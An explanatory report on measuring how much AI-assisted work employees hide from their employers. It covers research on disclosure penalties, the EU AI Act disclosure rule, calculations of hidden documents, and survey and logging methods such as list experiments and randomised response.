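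Disclosure also reduces trust. In *The transparency dilemma*, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona report 13 experiments on this effect. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, says the experiments involved over 5,000 participants and gives results for three cases. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that he used AI for grading, investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisement disclosed AI, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less. Saying that AI had only proofread the work, or that a human had checked it, didn't eliminate the loss of trust. Schilke and Reimann found that the effect was smaller, but still present, among evaluators with a favourable view of technology.

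Exposure by somebody else reduced trust even further. A worker who cares only about reputation therefore has to weigh the certain, smaller loss from disclosure against the possible, larger loss from exposure. If those losses are D and E, silence is the better choice whenever the chance of exposure is below D/E. If exposure did twice as much damage as disclosure, silence would be better at any chance below one half. For an ordinary internal memo, the real chance is probably much lower. The calculation doesn't fit the freelancers who believed clients could spot AI, because they also assumed that the clients didn't mind.

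People will even give up money to punish AI users. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026), one group of workers counted emojis in pictures and could take answers from an AI model. Then 491 people in the United Kingdom each received 40p, which they could keep or spend to destroy part of a worker's £1 bonus. Each penny spent destroyed 5p. On average, they destroyed 36% of the bonus of workers who had used AI for every task. The amount destroyed rose with the number of tasks on which the worker had used AI, though not all of it is a penalty for AI use, since some players of such games destroy money without provocation.

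Denying AI use didn't fully protect workers in that experiment. Participants punished workers who said they hadn't used AI more than workers they could see hadn't used it. An honest "no" on a declaration form may meet the same suspicion.

The evidence closest to real work comes from *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025), an experiment with 450 people hired on the freelance platform Upwork to categorise images. Each worker gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then switch. When the evaluator, who influenced further contracts, could see only accuracy, workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases. When the evaluator could also see how often they had switched, the rate fell to 26.2%, and accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. Workers knew the evaluator had been told to judge how accurate they would be on the same AI-assisted task, so relying on good advice should have helped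 them.

Most of the freelancers Hwang and colleagues interviewed denied that fear of clients' reactions kept them quiet about using AI. Almog's result casts some doubt on this, because workers on a similar platform used less AI when an evaluator could see it, which made their work less accurate. The workers in Almog's study had no way to use the AI's advice unseen, but an office worker may have a chatbot on her phone. If her firm starts showing managers the usage records, she may move her AI use to her phone instead of giving it up.

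Disclosure doesn't always carry a penalty. In the experiments by Reif and colleagues, the penalty disappeared when the task was digital and clearly suited to AI, and people who often used AI preferred to hire other users. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* describes an experiment in which disclosing AI use in research abstracts increased trust, because readers who saw no disclosure speculated about where the text had come from. According to *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), some people would tell colleagues about their AI use but not clients. Fear of judgement should therefore lead people to hide AI use more when their managers don't use it and when the work serves as proof of personal skill.

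The stigma of using AI at work may fade as AI becomes normal. *Inspired or entitled?* (October 2026) argues that AI use reveals less about a colleague once it is standard practice. But the stigma was still present in spring 2026, when the software company Atlassian showed 961 American knowledge workers the same email with or without a note about AI (*New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*). Respondents saw colleagues who disclosed AI use as lazier and were less likely to recommend them for prominent assignments, according to Allwork.Space's *Most Workers Use AI* (2026). In the same research, 94% of workers had used AI in the past month and nearly 80% said they disclosed it openly.

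In most of these experiments, people judged strangers from a short description. A manager who has worked with someone for ten years has better evidence about them than a note about AI, so the penalty could well be smaller.

### What disclosure rules ask for

Company policies and client contracts usually require a worker to tell a manager or client about AI use. Hwang and colleagues found that some clients wanted to hear about even minor uses but did not say which uses were too small to report. The example firm's tick box has the same problem if it records only whether the author used AI. The analyst who drafted a memo with a chatbot and a colleague who used AI to correct a comma should both tick it.

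Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act requires "deployers", the people and organisations that use AI systems professionally, to inform the public about some AI-generated content. They must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-generated or AI-altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Text is exempt if it has undergone "a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 50(4) applies from 2 August 2026.

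Most office documents fall outside this rule. The analyst's memo on import rules went to one client, so the firm didn't publish it. If the firm had posted it online as a public briefing, the article might have applied, but the manager's approval would probably have exempted it. The wording doesn't require the reviewer to know that AI produced the text. A firm that unknowingly publishes AI work can therefore comply if ordinary review is enough, but it could break the rule if nobody reviewed the text.

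The exemption also means that outsiders cannot count AI-written text by its labels, because an unlabeled article may have been written by a person, or by AI and then checked by an editor.

### Whether to make disclosure compulsory

The best argument for requiring disclosure is that reviewers need the information to decide what to check. The firm also needs declarations for its AI log, unless it can get the same facts from its software. A requirement would at least reach workers who stay silent because nobody has asked, who were the largest group among the freelancers interviewed.

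One objection to a disclosure rule is that it penalises honest workers. *The transparency dilemma* reports that disclosure reduces trust whether it is voluntary or mandatory. A worker who complies would therefore lose trust, while a colleague who conceals AI use would keep it unless someone found out. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI work makes people trust you less* suggests that fear of exposure could make workers comply if employers enforced the rule strictly, for example with AI detectors. But a detector that wrongly flags human work would cast suspicion on workers who had not used AI.

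The other objection is paperwork. If every spelling correction needs a declaration, the log will fill with entries that nobody needs to review, and people may stop taking the form seriously. Hwang and colleagues propose a "disclosure ladder" instead. Minor uses would need no declaration, supporting uses a brief note, and substantial contributions a summary of the process. Fully automated work might need approval in advance or an audit. They haven't tested the ladder, and it depends on the distinction between minor and major uses, which freelancers and clients disagreed about. A firm would have to give examples, such as "AI wrote the first draft", for everyone to understand the steps the same way.

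With such a threshold, it seems worth requiring workers to declare work that AI substantially produced. The penalty is harder to deal with, but Almog's experiment suggests one way to reduce it. Almog recorded every worker's use of AI advice in all conditions, and workers used it less when their evaluator could see the record. A firm could keep its AI log from the people who decide on pay and promotion. But the reviewer still has to know about the AI, and in many firms the manager who checks a memo also appraises its author.

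## Converting a share of workers into a share of work

Even if 57% of the AI users in a firm conceal their use, as a loose reading of Gillespie and colleagues suggests, the hidden share of the firm's AI-produced work could be 8%, a third or almost anything else. Getting from people to documents takes two more numbers:

hidden documents = people who conceal × documents per person × share of those documents made with undisclosed AI

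The formula assumes that the firm's software did not log the documents anyway.

The example firm's 200 staff finish an average of 50 documents each per quarter. Suppose that 160 of them use AI, and that 57% of those, about 91 people, conceal it at times. If each of the 91 conceals AI use in 2 documents out of 50, the firm has about 182 hidden documents. Adding the 2,000 in the log gives 2,182 AI-produced documents, so the hidden share is about 8%. If each conceals it in 11 documents instead, about 1,000 are hidden and the share is one third. A survey asking AI users whether they ever conceal their use would return 57% in both cases.

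| Hidden documents per concealer | Share of that person's output | Hidden documents in the firm | Hidden share (h) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4% | 182 | 8% |
| 5 | 10% | 455 | 19% |
| 11 | 22% | 1,001 | 33% |
| 29 | 58% | 2,639 | 57% |

For the hidden share to reach 57%, each concealer would have to hide 29 documents a quarter, more than half of everything they write. The share of AI users who conceal and the share of AI work that is hidden are certain to match only if concealers hide all their AI work, the other users log all of theirs, and both groups produce the same amount of it per person.

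The formula also omits people who use AI openly but forget to tick the box. The example firm has 69 open users. If each forgot three times in the quarter, they would add 207 hidden documents, more than its 91 concealers produce in the 8% case.

### How often people use AI

Surveys of how often people use AI give some idea of how much use they could hide. According to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 53% of US employees used AI in their role at least a few times a year as of August 2026, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% daily. About 60% of users therefore used it at least a few times a week. If the example firm's 91 concealers followed the same pattern, about 55 would do so. Eleven documents a quarter is less than one a week, so those 55 could easily reach that number, while many of the other 36 could not. These frequencies are compatible with a hidden share of either 8%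 or a third.

Frequent use is growing faster than the number of users. In February 2026, Kemp reported that 13% of employees used AI daily and 50% used it at all. By August, daily use had grown by about a quarter, but the number of users had grown by only 6%. Hidden work could therefore have grown considerably even if the share of users who conceal their AI use had stayed the same.

Daily use also varies by industry. Gallup puts it at 44% in technology, 29% in finance, 24% in professional services, and 8% to 17% in other industries. The example firm, which writes memos for clients, most resembles professional services, so about 48 of its 200 staff might use AI every day.

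Many people who count as AI users rarely use it. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) describes a March 2026 survey in which 55% of workers had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 listed tasks. Of those workers, 24% had used it every day in the past week and 30% had not used it that week. Not every user writes with AI, either. Kemp, in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, reports that 51% of AI users use it for writing and editing and 49% for search or research. Someone who only looks things up may use AI every day without disclosing it and still produce no documents containing undisclosed AI writing.

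### Employee-initiated use in Germany

The most detailed evidence on AI use that employees start themselves comes from DiWaBe 2.0, a survey of about 9,800 employees in Germany between July and December 2024. *Low Barriers, High Stakes* (Arntz, Baum and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64% used AI at work but only 20% did so often or always. The total is high partly because the survey counted translation software, voice assistants, diagnostic tools and robots as well as chatbots. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports on generative AI alone in six European countries in early 2026, and the highest share of workers using it was 36%, in the United Kingdom.

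Only about a third of the German users said their employer had formally introduced their main AI tool, and surveys of firms found AI in only between one in ten and one in four German establishments. The survey of users didn't cover whether the other two thirds were hiding their use. An employee who found a translation tool herself would count as an informal user even if she had shown it to the whole department and her manager paid for it. Another may use the company's own assistant for every report without telling anyone. Arntz and colleagues say only that informal use may "potentially" happen without the employer's knowledge.

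The gap between the worker and firm surveys does not measure concealment either. Firm surveys usually count a bakery and a car maker as one firm each, so a quarter of firms could employ well over half of all workers. The result also depends on who answers the survey. Bick and colleagues report that 26% of German firms used AI in 2025, based on a survey aimed at people responsible for IT, but they also cite a survey of senior executives that found 65%.

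The German results are more useful as evidence of how often people use AI. Among formal users, whose employer introduced their main tool, 45% used AI often or always, compared with 23% of informal users. In a group of 300 users, about 100 would be formal users, 45 of them frequent, and about 200 would be informal users, 46 of them frequent. Informal users would therefore be two-thirds of all users but only about half of the frequent ones. If concealers also use AI less often than other users, which nobody has shown, their share of AI-produced work will be smaller than their share of AI users.

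### Working hours that involve AI

The share of workers who use AI can be much larger than the share of working time that involves it. According to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, in the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of employed Americans had used generative AI for work in the past week, but only 6.3% of working hours involved it. That works out at about 16% of users' working hours, or a little over six hours in a 40-hour week.

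The 6.3% is approximate because it is the midpoint of a lower and an upper bound derived from survey answers (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*). Respondents report whether they used AI on one workday, several or all of them, and choose a range for the time they spent on it each day, such as 15 minutes to an hour. The resulting bounds can be far apart. For the second half of 2024, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) puts them at 1% and 5% of all hours.

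The share of working hours spent using generative AI also varies by occupation, reaching 15.1% in computer and mathematical jobs in the second quarter of 2026. The number of workers who use AI is a poor guide to this share. In *Mind the Gap*, American workers were about 1.7 times as likely as Italian workers to use generative AI, but the share of working hours spent using it was more than three times as high in the United States.

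A firm can't use the hours figure as its share of AI-produced documents. An analyst can produce an AI document in ten minutes by having a chatbot draft a memo. Her colleague might spend two hours asking a chatbot about tariff codes and then write the memo himself. The example firm's log already lists 20% of its documents as AI-produced, which is consistent with an hours figure of 6.3%.

### Heavy users and uneven output

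People who use AI on more days also tend to use it for longer each day. In 2024 data from the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*, 52% of those who used generative AI every workday spent an hour or more a day on it, compared with 7.3% of those who had used it in the past month but not the past week.

Job descriptions don't identify these people well. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked American workers which of their tasks they regularly use generative AI for. The task accounted for only about 11% of the variation in the answers. Adding the worker's identity raised that to 44%, while age, sex, education and race added almost nothing. Two analysts with the same job title may therefore produce very different amounts of AI work, and a firm can't safely estimate one analyst's amount from the other's.

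This is a problem for a survey of only some of the staff. Suppose that 20 heavy users at the example firm account for 800 of its 1,000 hidden documents, 40 each. A random sample of 50 staff would include five of them on average, but could easily include three or seven. Scaled up to the whole firm, the estimate of hidden documents from heavy users would be 480 with three in the sample and 1,120 with seven. With only 200 staff, it is better to survey everyone.

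Multiplying averages can also give the wrong total when prolific writers conceal AI use more, or less, often than others do. Take two concealers who average 50 documents each and whose concealment rates average 22%. Multiplying the averages gives 22 hidden documents between them. But if one writes 75 documents and conceals AI use in 40%, while the other writes 25 and conceals it in 4%, the total is 31. If the slower writer is the one who conceals 40%, the total is 13. Across all 91 concealers, the first pattern would give a hidden share of about 41% and the second about 23%, even though the averages are the same. The firm therefore has to multiply each person's document count by that person's concealment rate before adding up the results.

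### Where "substantial" begins

The threshold for counting work as AI-produced can change the result as much as people's behaviour does. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) describes a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed adults about ten tasks. Among workers who design software or computer systems, 57% used AI for some of that work, but only 10% had AI do all or nearly all of it. For each of the other nine tasks, fewer than 7% of the workers who do the task had AI do all or nearly all of it, although 46% of those who analyse data used AI for that task.

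Suppose staff at the example firm report using AI in 1,000 unlogged documents, and AI wrote a substantial part of one in five. Counting only those leaves 200 hidden documents and lowers the hidden share from a third to 9%. The log has to use the same threshold as the survey. If staff log a document when AI only corrected a comma, but the survey counts only whole drafts, the calculation will understate the hidden share.

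Editing probably matters less than how much of the work AI did initially. Workers in Epoch AI's survey reported using 66% of AI outputs as they were or with minor changes, and substantially reworking or redoing only 5%. If those reports are accurate, most documents that begin as AI drafts would still count as AI-produced after editing.

### A question about documents

A survey meant to estimate hidden work should ask about finished documents rather than habits. The example firm could ask, "Of the last ten documents you finished, for how many did AI write the first draft or at least one whole section?" and then, "For how many of those did you tick the AI box?" Subtracting the second answer from the first gives the number of undeclared documents. The firm would still have to remove any it can match to its licensed assistant's records.

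Bick and colleagues showed each worker ten important tasks from their occupation and asked which ones they did and which ones they used AI for. This is much more informative than asking whether someone uses AI at work, but the result is still a share of people rather than of work. About 61% of those who prepare research reports use AI for that task, but this doesn't mean that AI had a part in 61% of research reports.

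The firm needs to weight each answer by the person's output, which it can take from its document system. If an analyst finished 60 documents in the quarter, and three of her last ten were undeclared AI work, she adds an estimated 18 to the total. Across all 200 staff, the weighted average would be about 0.2 undeclared AI documents in ten if the hidden share were 8%, and about 1 in ten if it were a third. The firm can therefore distinguish two cases that would look identical if staff were asked only whether they conceal AI use.

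Asking staff about their last ten documents has drawbacks. A fast writer may finish ten in a fortnight, while a slow one has to think back over several months, and the end of a quarter may bring unusual work. The firm could instead pick ten of each person's documents at random from the whole quarter and show their titles, which would also help people remember. But staff would then see that the firm can link their answers to particular documents, and some might answer "none" to be safe.

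## Asking people about AI use so that they answer truthfully

Some staff may not answer questions about AI use honestly, however carefully a firm words them. A study of students suggests the error could be large. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI use*, surveyed 338 undergraduates, about 60% of whom reported using AI. The same students put their peers' use at about 90%. Ling and colleagues conclude that social desirability bias is a key cause of the gap. If the true figure were 90%, the direct question would have missed a third of users.

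### The gap between students and their peers

In an anonymous survey at one university, Ling and colleagues asked students whether and how often they used AI, then asked the same about a typical peer. Every respondent is also one of the peers, so the two sets of answers should average out to the same figure, according to the University of Chicago, but they didn't. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Alex Imas, one of the researchers, said the most common answer for a student's own use was zero to one day a week, while the median answer for others was four to five.

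The researchers then described the gap to a separate sample of 98 undergraduates and asked what explained it. Most pointed to shame or a fear of seeming unable to do the work. But one student, quoted in The Hechinger Report, thought that only a few students rely on AI for coursework and that they make everyone else assume it is normal. If so, students overestimate their peers' AI use, just as they often overestimate how much their peers drink. The follow-up survey can't settle which explanation is right, because it collected students' opinions about other students' motives.

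The Hechinger Report describes the 90% as the share of students who believed that the average student uses AI, so it may not be an estimate of how many students do. If 60% of students used AI, the average student would be a user. If all students were honest and well informed, 60% would then say they use AI and 100% would say the average student does. The difference in days per week doesn't have this flaw, so something other than wording probably contributes, but the 30-point difference doesn't measure how much.

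Imas concedes that the researchers have no ground truth, though he would guess 90%. Direct questions have produced high figures elsewhere. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (Contractor and Reyes, 2025) reports that over 80% of students at a selective American college said they used AI for academic work. In a spring 2026 survey described in the blog post *Research paper* (2026), 84% of respondents said they used it at least weekly. The 60% figure is therefore dated, and many students evidently don't mind admitting to AI use.

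The size of the gap isn't a reliable estimate for employees, because a student who submits an AI essay defeats the purpose of the assignment, whereas an employer mostly wants the memo. Imas also points out that the bias could reverse in a workplace that encourages AI, where people who avoid it might exaggerate their use. A firm could easily employ both kinds of worker, and their errors would partly cancel out in the average. But to estimate hidden work, a firm needs to ask about failing to declare AI use, and hardly anyone would exaggerate that.

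### Direct questions and anonymity

The simplest estimate comes from asking people directly and calculating the share who say yes. If 35% of 1,000 respondents say yes, the margin of error is about 3 points either way. That margin accounts for chance but not for false answers. If 35% of workers hide AI use and a third of them deny it in the survey, the estimate will be about 23%, and surveying more people will narrow the margin without correcting the estimate.

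*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) argues that people distort an answer only when they have an audience in mind, think it could learn or infer their answer, think they know which answer it prefers, and expect bad consequences if they give a different one. An employer is an unusually threatening audience because it can dismiss people. A firm can't do much to stop employees from having an audience in mind or thinking they know which answer it prefers, but it can make answers harder to trace and promise not to punish anyone for them.

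If the example firm's human resources department emails each employee a personal link, staff have good reason to suspect that somebody can match answers to names. An outside research company could use one shared link instead, though a few people might answer twice. It should also ask for few personal details. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that postcode, gender and date of birth are together enough to identify 87% of Americans. In a firm of 200, department, grade and age group might be enough to identify an employee.

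If the survey is fully anonymous, the firm can no longer weight each person's answers by the number of documents they finished. The outside company could keep the link to the document system and give the firm only totals, but staff would have to trust that their answers stay confidential. Asking people roughly how many documents they finished is less accurate but keeps the survey anonymous.

Promises of anonymity can also backfire, because heavy emphasis on it may alert respondents to how sensitive a question is, as Bursztyn and colleagues note. A short statement of who will see the answers is probably better than lengthy reassurance. Evidence that anonymity helps is limited, but a small study of programming students suggests it may. *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025) reports that about a third of those who had generated code with AI admitted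 to plagiarism in an anonymous survey. Only one of 15 students invited to an interview accepted, though some of the others may have been busy.

Forgiving wording can make it easier for people to admit undisclosed AI use. The example firm might begin with "People differ in how often they remember to tick the AI box". Bursztyn and colleagues recommend keeping such an introduction under 25 words and leaving out moral terms. They describe the evidence for forgiving wording as mixed, and one study of four sensitive topics found no consistent effect. Such wording is easy to include, but a firm shouldn't rely on it.

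### Questions about colleagues

Workers may find it easier to report on others than on themselves. Each of the example firm's 200 staff could think of the five colleagues they work with most and state how many have finished AI-drafted documents without declaring them. That would produce 1,000 assessments. If the answers added up to 250, the firm couldn't conclude that 250 people conceal AI use, because it employs only 200. Several people had counted the same colleague. The estimate has to be a ratio:

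share who conceal = concealers reported ÷ colleagues assessed = 250 ÷ 1,000 = 25%

The ratio corrects the total but doesn't adjust for some people being counted more often than others. An analyst who works on five projects may appear in fifteen people's answers, while a colleague who works alone appears in none. If well-connected staff conceal AI use more than others do, the estimate will be too high.

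Colleagues also have to know about the AI use. Nobody saw the analyst draft her memo on import rules with a chatbot on her personal account, so an honest colleague wouldn't count her. Other people guess, often from their own habits. Education Week (2026) reports that teenagers who had used chatbots for schoolwork were more likely than others to believe that their fellow students cheat with AI. They may be projecting, or they may have friends who do the same.

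Bursztyn and colleagues find little evidence on how accurately people answer questions about their peers. They expect such questions to work best in close groups of similar people, and advise naming the group exactly, because "colleagues" could mean a team or a profession. Questions about peers are therefore better for checking whether a figure from direct questions looks implausibly low than for replacing it.

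### List experiments

A list experiment lets people admit to something without anyone being able to tell that they did. Researchers divide respondents into two groups at random. One group sees a list of harmless statements, and the other sees the same list with the sensitive statement added. Everyone reports only how many statements are true of them. For office workers, the lists might look like this:

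- I worked from home at least one day last week.
- I usually start work before 8 a.m.
- I usually finish work after 7 p.m.
- I travelled abroad for work last week.
- (second group only) AI wrote the first draft of the last document I finished, and I did not declare it.

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any difference between their mean counts should come from the fifth statement. If the mean is 2.45 with that statement and 2.10 without it, the estimate is 2.45 − 2.10 = 0.35, or 35%.

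The protection makes the estimate much less precise, because only half the respondents see the sensitive statement and the harmless statements add noise to the counts. Suppose that 1,000 workers from many firms take part, 500 in each group, and that the counts have a variance near 1. The standard error of the difference is √(1/500 + 1/500), or about 0.063, which gives a margin of about 12 points. A direct question to the same 1,000 people would have a margin of 3 points. Using typical values from past studies, Blair and colleagues calculate that a list experiment needs about 14 times as many people as a direct question to be equally precise.

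Researchers can recover some of this precision with a double list experiment, in which everyone answers two lists. The sensitive statement appears in the first list for half of them and in the second for the rest, which halves the variance and would reduce the 12-point margin to about 9. Choosing harmless statements that are rarely true of the same person, such as starting early and finishing late, also improves precision, because the number of true statements varies less from person to person. Such pairs also make it rarer for every statement to be true of someone, in which case a truthful count would reveal their answer to the sensitive one.

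Even with these improvements, small studies give imprecise estimates. Bazer (2025), in *Unveiling the Use of AI Tools for Written Assignments among Students*, registered a plan for two list experiments among 600 students in the Philippines, partly to compare different kinds of student. With 300 students in each group, a single list would have a margin of error of about 16 points even for the overall figure. Blair and colleagues found that even 2,000 respondents are too few to reliably detect a difference between subgroups unless it exceeds 20 points.

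The method also assumes that adding the sensitive statement does not change how people respond to the others, and that they count honestly. A worker who fears any suspicion can leave the sensitive statement out of her count, and one in a hurry can type "2" without counting.

A list experiment among Vietnamese students shows what the method can find and how uncertain the result is. Nguyen and Goto (2024) surveyed 1,386 undergraduates at Thai Nguyen University in May 2023 for *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, in three groups of about 460. The first group saw four harmless statements, such as having received a top mark. The second saw the same four plus one about having cheated with ChatGPT, and the third saw the four plus one about intending to. The first group then answered direct questions about both cheating and intending to cheat.

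| Behaviour | List experiment | Direct question | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had cheated with ChatGPT | 23.7% | 9.6% | 14.0 points |
| Intended to cheat with ChatGPT | 21.6% | 22.5% | −0.9 points |

Students had reason to hide past cheating, because repeat offenders faced expulsion and the survey invitation came through their own schools' systems. Admitting an intention to cheat carried no such penalty, which may be why more than twice as many students directly admitted planning to cheat as having cheated. This makes it plausible that the list revealed cheating that students had concealed. But the 14-point difference has a margin of almost 14 points, so the true figure could be anything from nearly zero to 28. The subgroup results are weaker still. Nguyen and Goto report that about 33% of women in later years had cheated, 43 points more than among newly enrolled women, which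 implies an impossible rate of about minus 10% for the newly enrolled.

### Randomised response and the crosswise method

In randomised response, chance rather than a list hides the answer. Each respondent privately rolls a die before answering a yes-or-no question. Anyone who rolls a one says "yes", anyone who rolls a six says "no", and everyone else tells the truth. A "yes" then proves nothing about the person who gave it. Across a large group, though, about one sixth of respondents say yes because of the die and two thirds answer truthfully, so:

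share saying yes = 1/6 + 2/3 × true share

If 40% say yes, the estimate is (0.40 − 1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 35%. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error is between 4 and 5 percentage points. This is much smaller than for a single list experiment, because everybody answers the sensitive question and the die adds less noise than the list's four unrelated statements.

The rules require an innocent person who rolls a one to say "yes" to something she didn't do, and some people refuse. If a tenth of respondents say "no" whatever they roll, the share saying yes falls from 40% to 36% and the estimate falls from 35% to 29%. If enough people do this, the share saying yes drops below one sixth and the estimate becomes negative. In experiments that Bursztyn and colleagues cite, fewer than 23% of respondents trusted the procedure to guarantee anonymity, even though more than 79% said they had fully understood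 the instructions.

The crosswise method avoids the forced "yes". Respondents see a sensitive statement beside a harmless one with a known probability, such as "My mother was born in January or February". They report only whether their two answers are the same or different, so neither reply sounds like a confession. If one person in six has a mother born in those months, the formula is the same as for the die, and 40% replying "different" again gives an estimate of 35%. An employer shouldn't use the respondent's own birthday, because it has that on file and could work out the sensitive answer of anyone it identified.

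Crosswise surveys tend to produce false positives when people answer carelessly. Sayed, Cruyff and colleagues (2026), in *The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering*, explain that random answers pull the estimate towards 50%. If a share g of respondents pick at random:

estimate = (1 − g) × true share + g/2

If nobody conceals AI use but 10% of respondents answer at random, the survey will show that 5% conceal it. In earlier studies, between 2% and 19% of respondents admitted to answering randomly, and at 19% the false figure would be nearly 10%. Random answering barely changes the estimate when the true share is close to half.

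Researchers have often taken a higher estimate of bad behaviour as a sign that a method gets more honest answers, but with the crosswise method it may therefore reflect only confusion. Sayed and colleagues suggest adding a control question in the same format whose right answer they already know. People who answer at random get it wrong half the time, so if 5% of replies are wrong, about 10% of respondents are probably guessing, and the formula above can remove their effect. The researchers applied a version of this correction to surveys on doping among elite athletes, and it could lower the estimates substantially. They caution that only studies with a known true share can show whether the corrected figures are right.

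### How the methods compare with the truth

Blair and colleagues collected 30 years of list experiments and compared them with direct questions on the same topics. *Errata on Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)* reports that, across 196 experiments in which researchers expected underreporting, direct answers were on average only 3.5 points lower than the list estimates after correction. With 1,000 respondents, a list experiment can be expected to come closer to the truth only if direct answers are more than 5.6 points too low. With 2,000 respondents, the threshold is 3.9 points. The direct question is therefore the better choice for a typical sensitive topic and a survey of ordinary size.

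But a small difference between two questions doesn't prove that people answered both honestly. Bursztyn and colleagues looked for studies that checked each person's answer against records, and some found severe underreporting. Among Ugandan businesses, 85% of tax evaders denied evading tax when asked directly. This shows how far direct answers can be from the truth when people have a lot to lose, but tax evasion is a crime, so the figure is a poor guide to how many people would deny using AI to write a memo.

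The indirect methods were not reliably more accurate than direct questions in such checks. Bursztyn and colleagues found only two studies that tested list experiments against individual records, and in both the list was less accurate than the direct question. In the Ugandan study, about 18% of the reports of tax evasion were false when people were asked with the list, compared with 5% when they were asked directly, apparently because respondents misunderstood the list task. In the other study, which was about voting, people seemed to give a plausible number without working through the statements. Estimates from randomised response ranged from below zero to more than double the true figure.

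Bursztyn and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a method by what respondents want to protect. List experiments suit people who fear others' judgement, while randomised response suits legally risky behaviour if respondents can follow complicated instructions. Neither helps someone who doesn't want to admit the behaviour to herself, because she still has to read the statement and decide whether it is true.

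Privacy also can't make people answer truthfully if they don't realise that the question applies to them. Kapoor, writing for the University of California, describes a study of more than 95,000 American students in spring 2024 that used an indirect method to ask about cheating. At least 9% of AI users reported it. Igor Chirikov, who led the study, called the figure conservative, partly because students had to recognise that their use wasn't allowed. Office workers who regard a chatbot as ordinary software pose the same problem.

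Nobody appears to have published a list experiment, randomised response survey or crosswise survey of employees who hide AI use from their employer. The closest study is *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which in July 2026 surveyed 2,500 people paid to take part in research on the platform Prolific, where the researcher is in effect the client. Of the 504 who answered directly, 11.3% said they had ever used AI to help complete a study. A double list experiment with the other 1,996 gave 14.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

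Workers' ChatGPT histories suggest more hidden use than that result does. Sehgal and colleagues matched the histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT every week to the times of the workers' submissions. By this measure, 68% had used ChatGPT on at least one study. About 63% of the people in the survey said they used ChatGPT weekly. If 68% of those had used it on a study, the true figure for the whole survey would be at least 43%, three times the list estimate.

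Lying is only one possible reason. The 408 workers had made an average of about 1,750 submissions each, and AI assistance appeared in 1% of the total, so many may have forgotten a single use two years earlier. An AI model classified the chats, and one mistake among a worker's hundreds of submissions would be enough to count that worker as a user. People who donate their chat histories may also differ from those who answer surveys. Even so, the study gives good reason not to treat agreement between a list and a direct question as proof that both are right. It also supports asking about recent work, since people asked whether they have "ever" used AI may forget older uses.

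### Choosing a method

For a firm, size rules out some methods before sensitivity comes into it. Suppose that a third of the example firm's AI-produced work is hidden, which means 1,000 of its 10,000 documents. If staff finish similar numbers of documents, about 10% of them would have an undeclared AI draft as their most recent one. The firm could put that to all 200 staff in any of three ways:

| Method | Margin of error | Range around a true 10% |
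| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct question | 4 points | 6% to 14% |
| Randomised response with a die | 9 points | 1% to 19% |
| Single list experiment | 28 points | −18% to 38% |

The list experiment would be useless here. The die would give a better estimate than the direct question only if everybody followed its rules and direct answers were more than about 4 percentage points too low. For that, about 40% of the people with an undeclared draft would have to lie. A direct question can also cover ten documents per person, which narrows its margin of error further, whereas the indirect methods handle one yes-or-no statement at a time.

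A reasonable rule depends on how many people will actually answer and what they stand to lose. The boundaries are approximate.

| Expected respondents | Staff risk embarrassment at most | Staff risk discipline or dismissal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 1,000 | Direct anonymous question | Direct anonymous question run by an outsider, with the result treated as a minimum |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | Direct anonymous question | Direct question for half, randomised response or crosswise with a control question for the other half |
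| Over 2,000 | Direct anonymous question, plus a double list for some staff if the result looks too low | Double list for most, direct question for the rest |

The firm can ask a separate group directly and compare the results, but it should expect to detect only a large difference. Blair and colleagues calculate that, with 1,000 people, comparing a list with a direct question has a good chance of revealing bias only if the bias exceeds 16 points. Before using any indirect method, the firm should try it on a few dozen staff with a statement whose true answer it already knows, such as whether they attended last week's staff meeting. If the method gives the wrong figure for attendance, it won't give the right one for AI use.

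## Finding AI use in network, account and device records

A firm that doubts its staff's answers about AI use can check what its computers recorded while the staff worked. These records don't depend on anyone's memory or honesty, but they show website visits, logins, installed programs and payments rather than finished documents.

### What each record counts

Suppose the analyst at the example firm used a chatbot in the browser on her work computer to draft her memo on import rules. The firm's web proxy, a server that passes on its staff's internet traffic, would log that her computer contacted the chatbot at 10:42 and again at 10:51. The browser encrypts what she typed, so the proxy usually wouldn't log it, and the entries would look much the same if she had used the chatbot for something unrelated to work.

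Sign-in records identify people more reliably. Many firms use single sign-on, which lets staff open different services with one company login. Okta, which sells such a system, has used its customers' anonymised records to track more than 100 AI products. Sign-in records would omit the analyst because she used her personal account.

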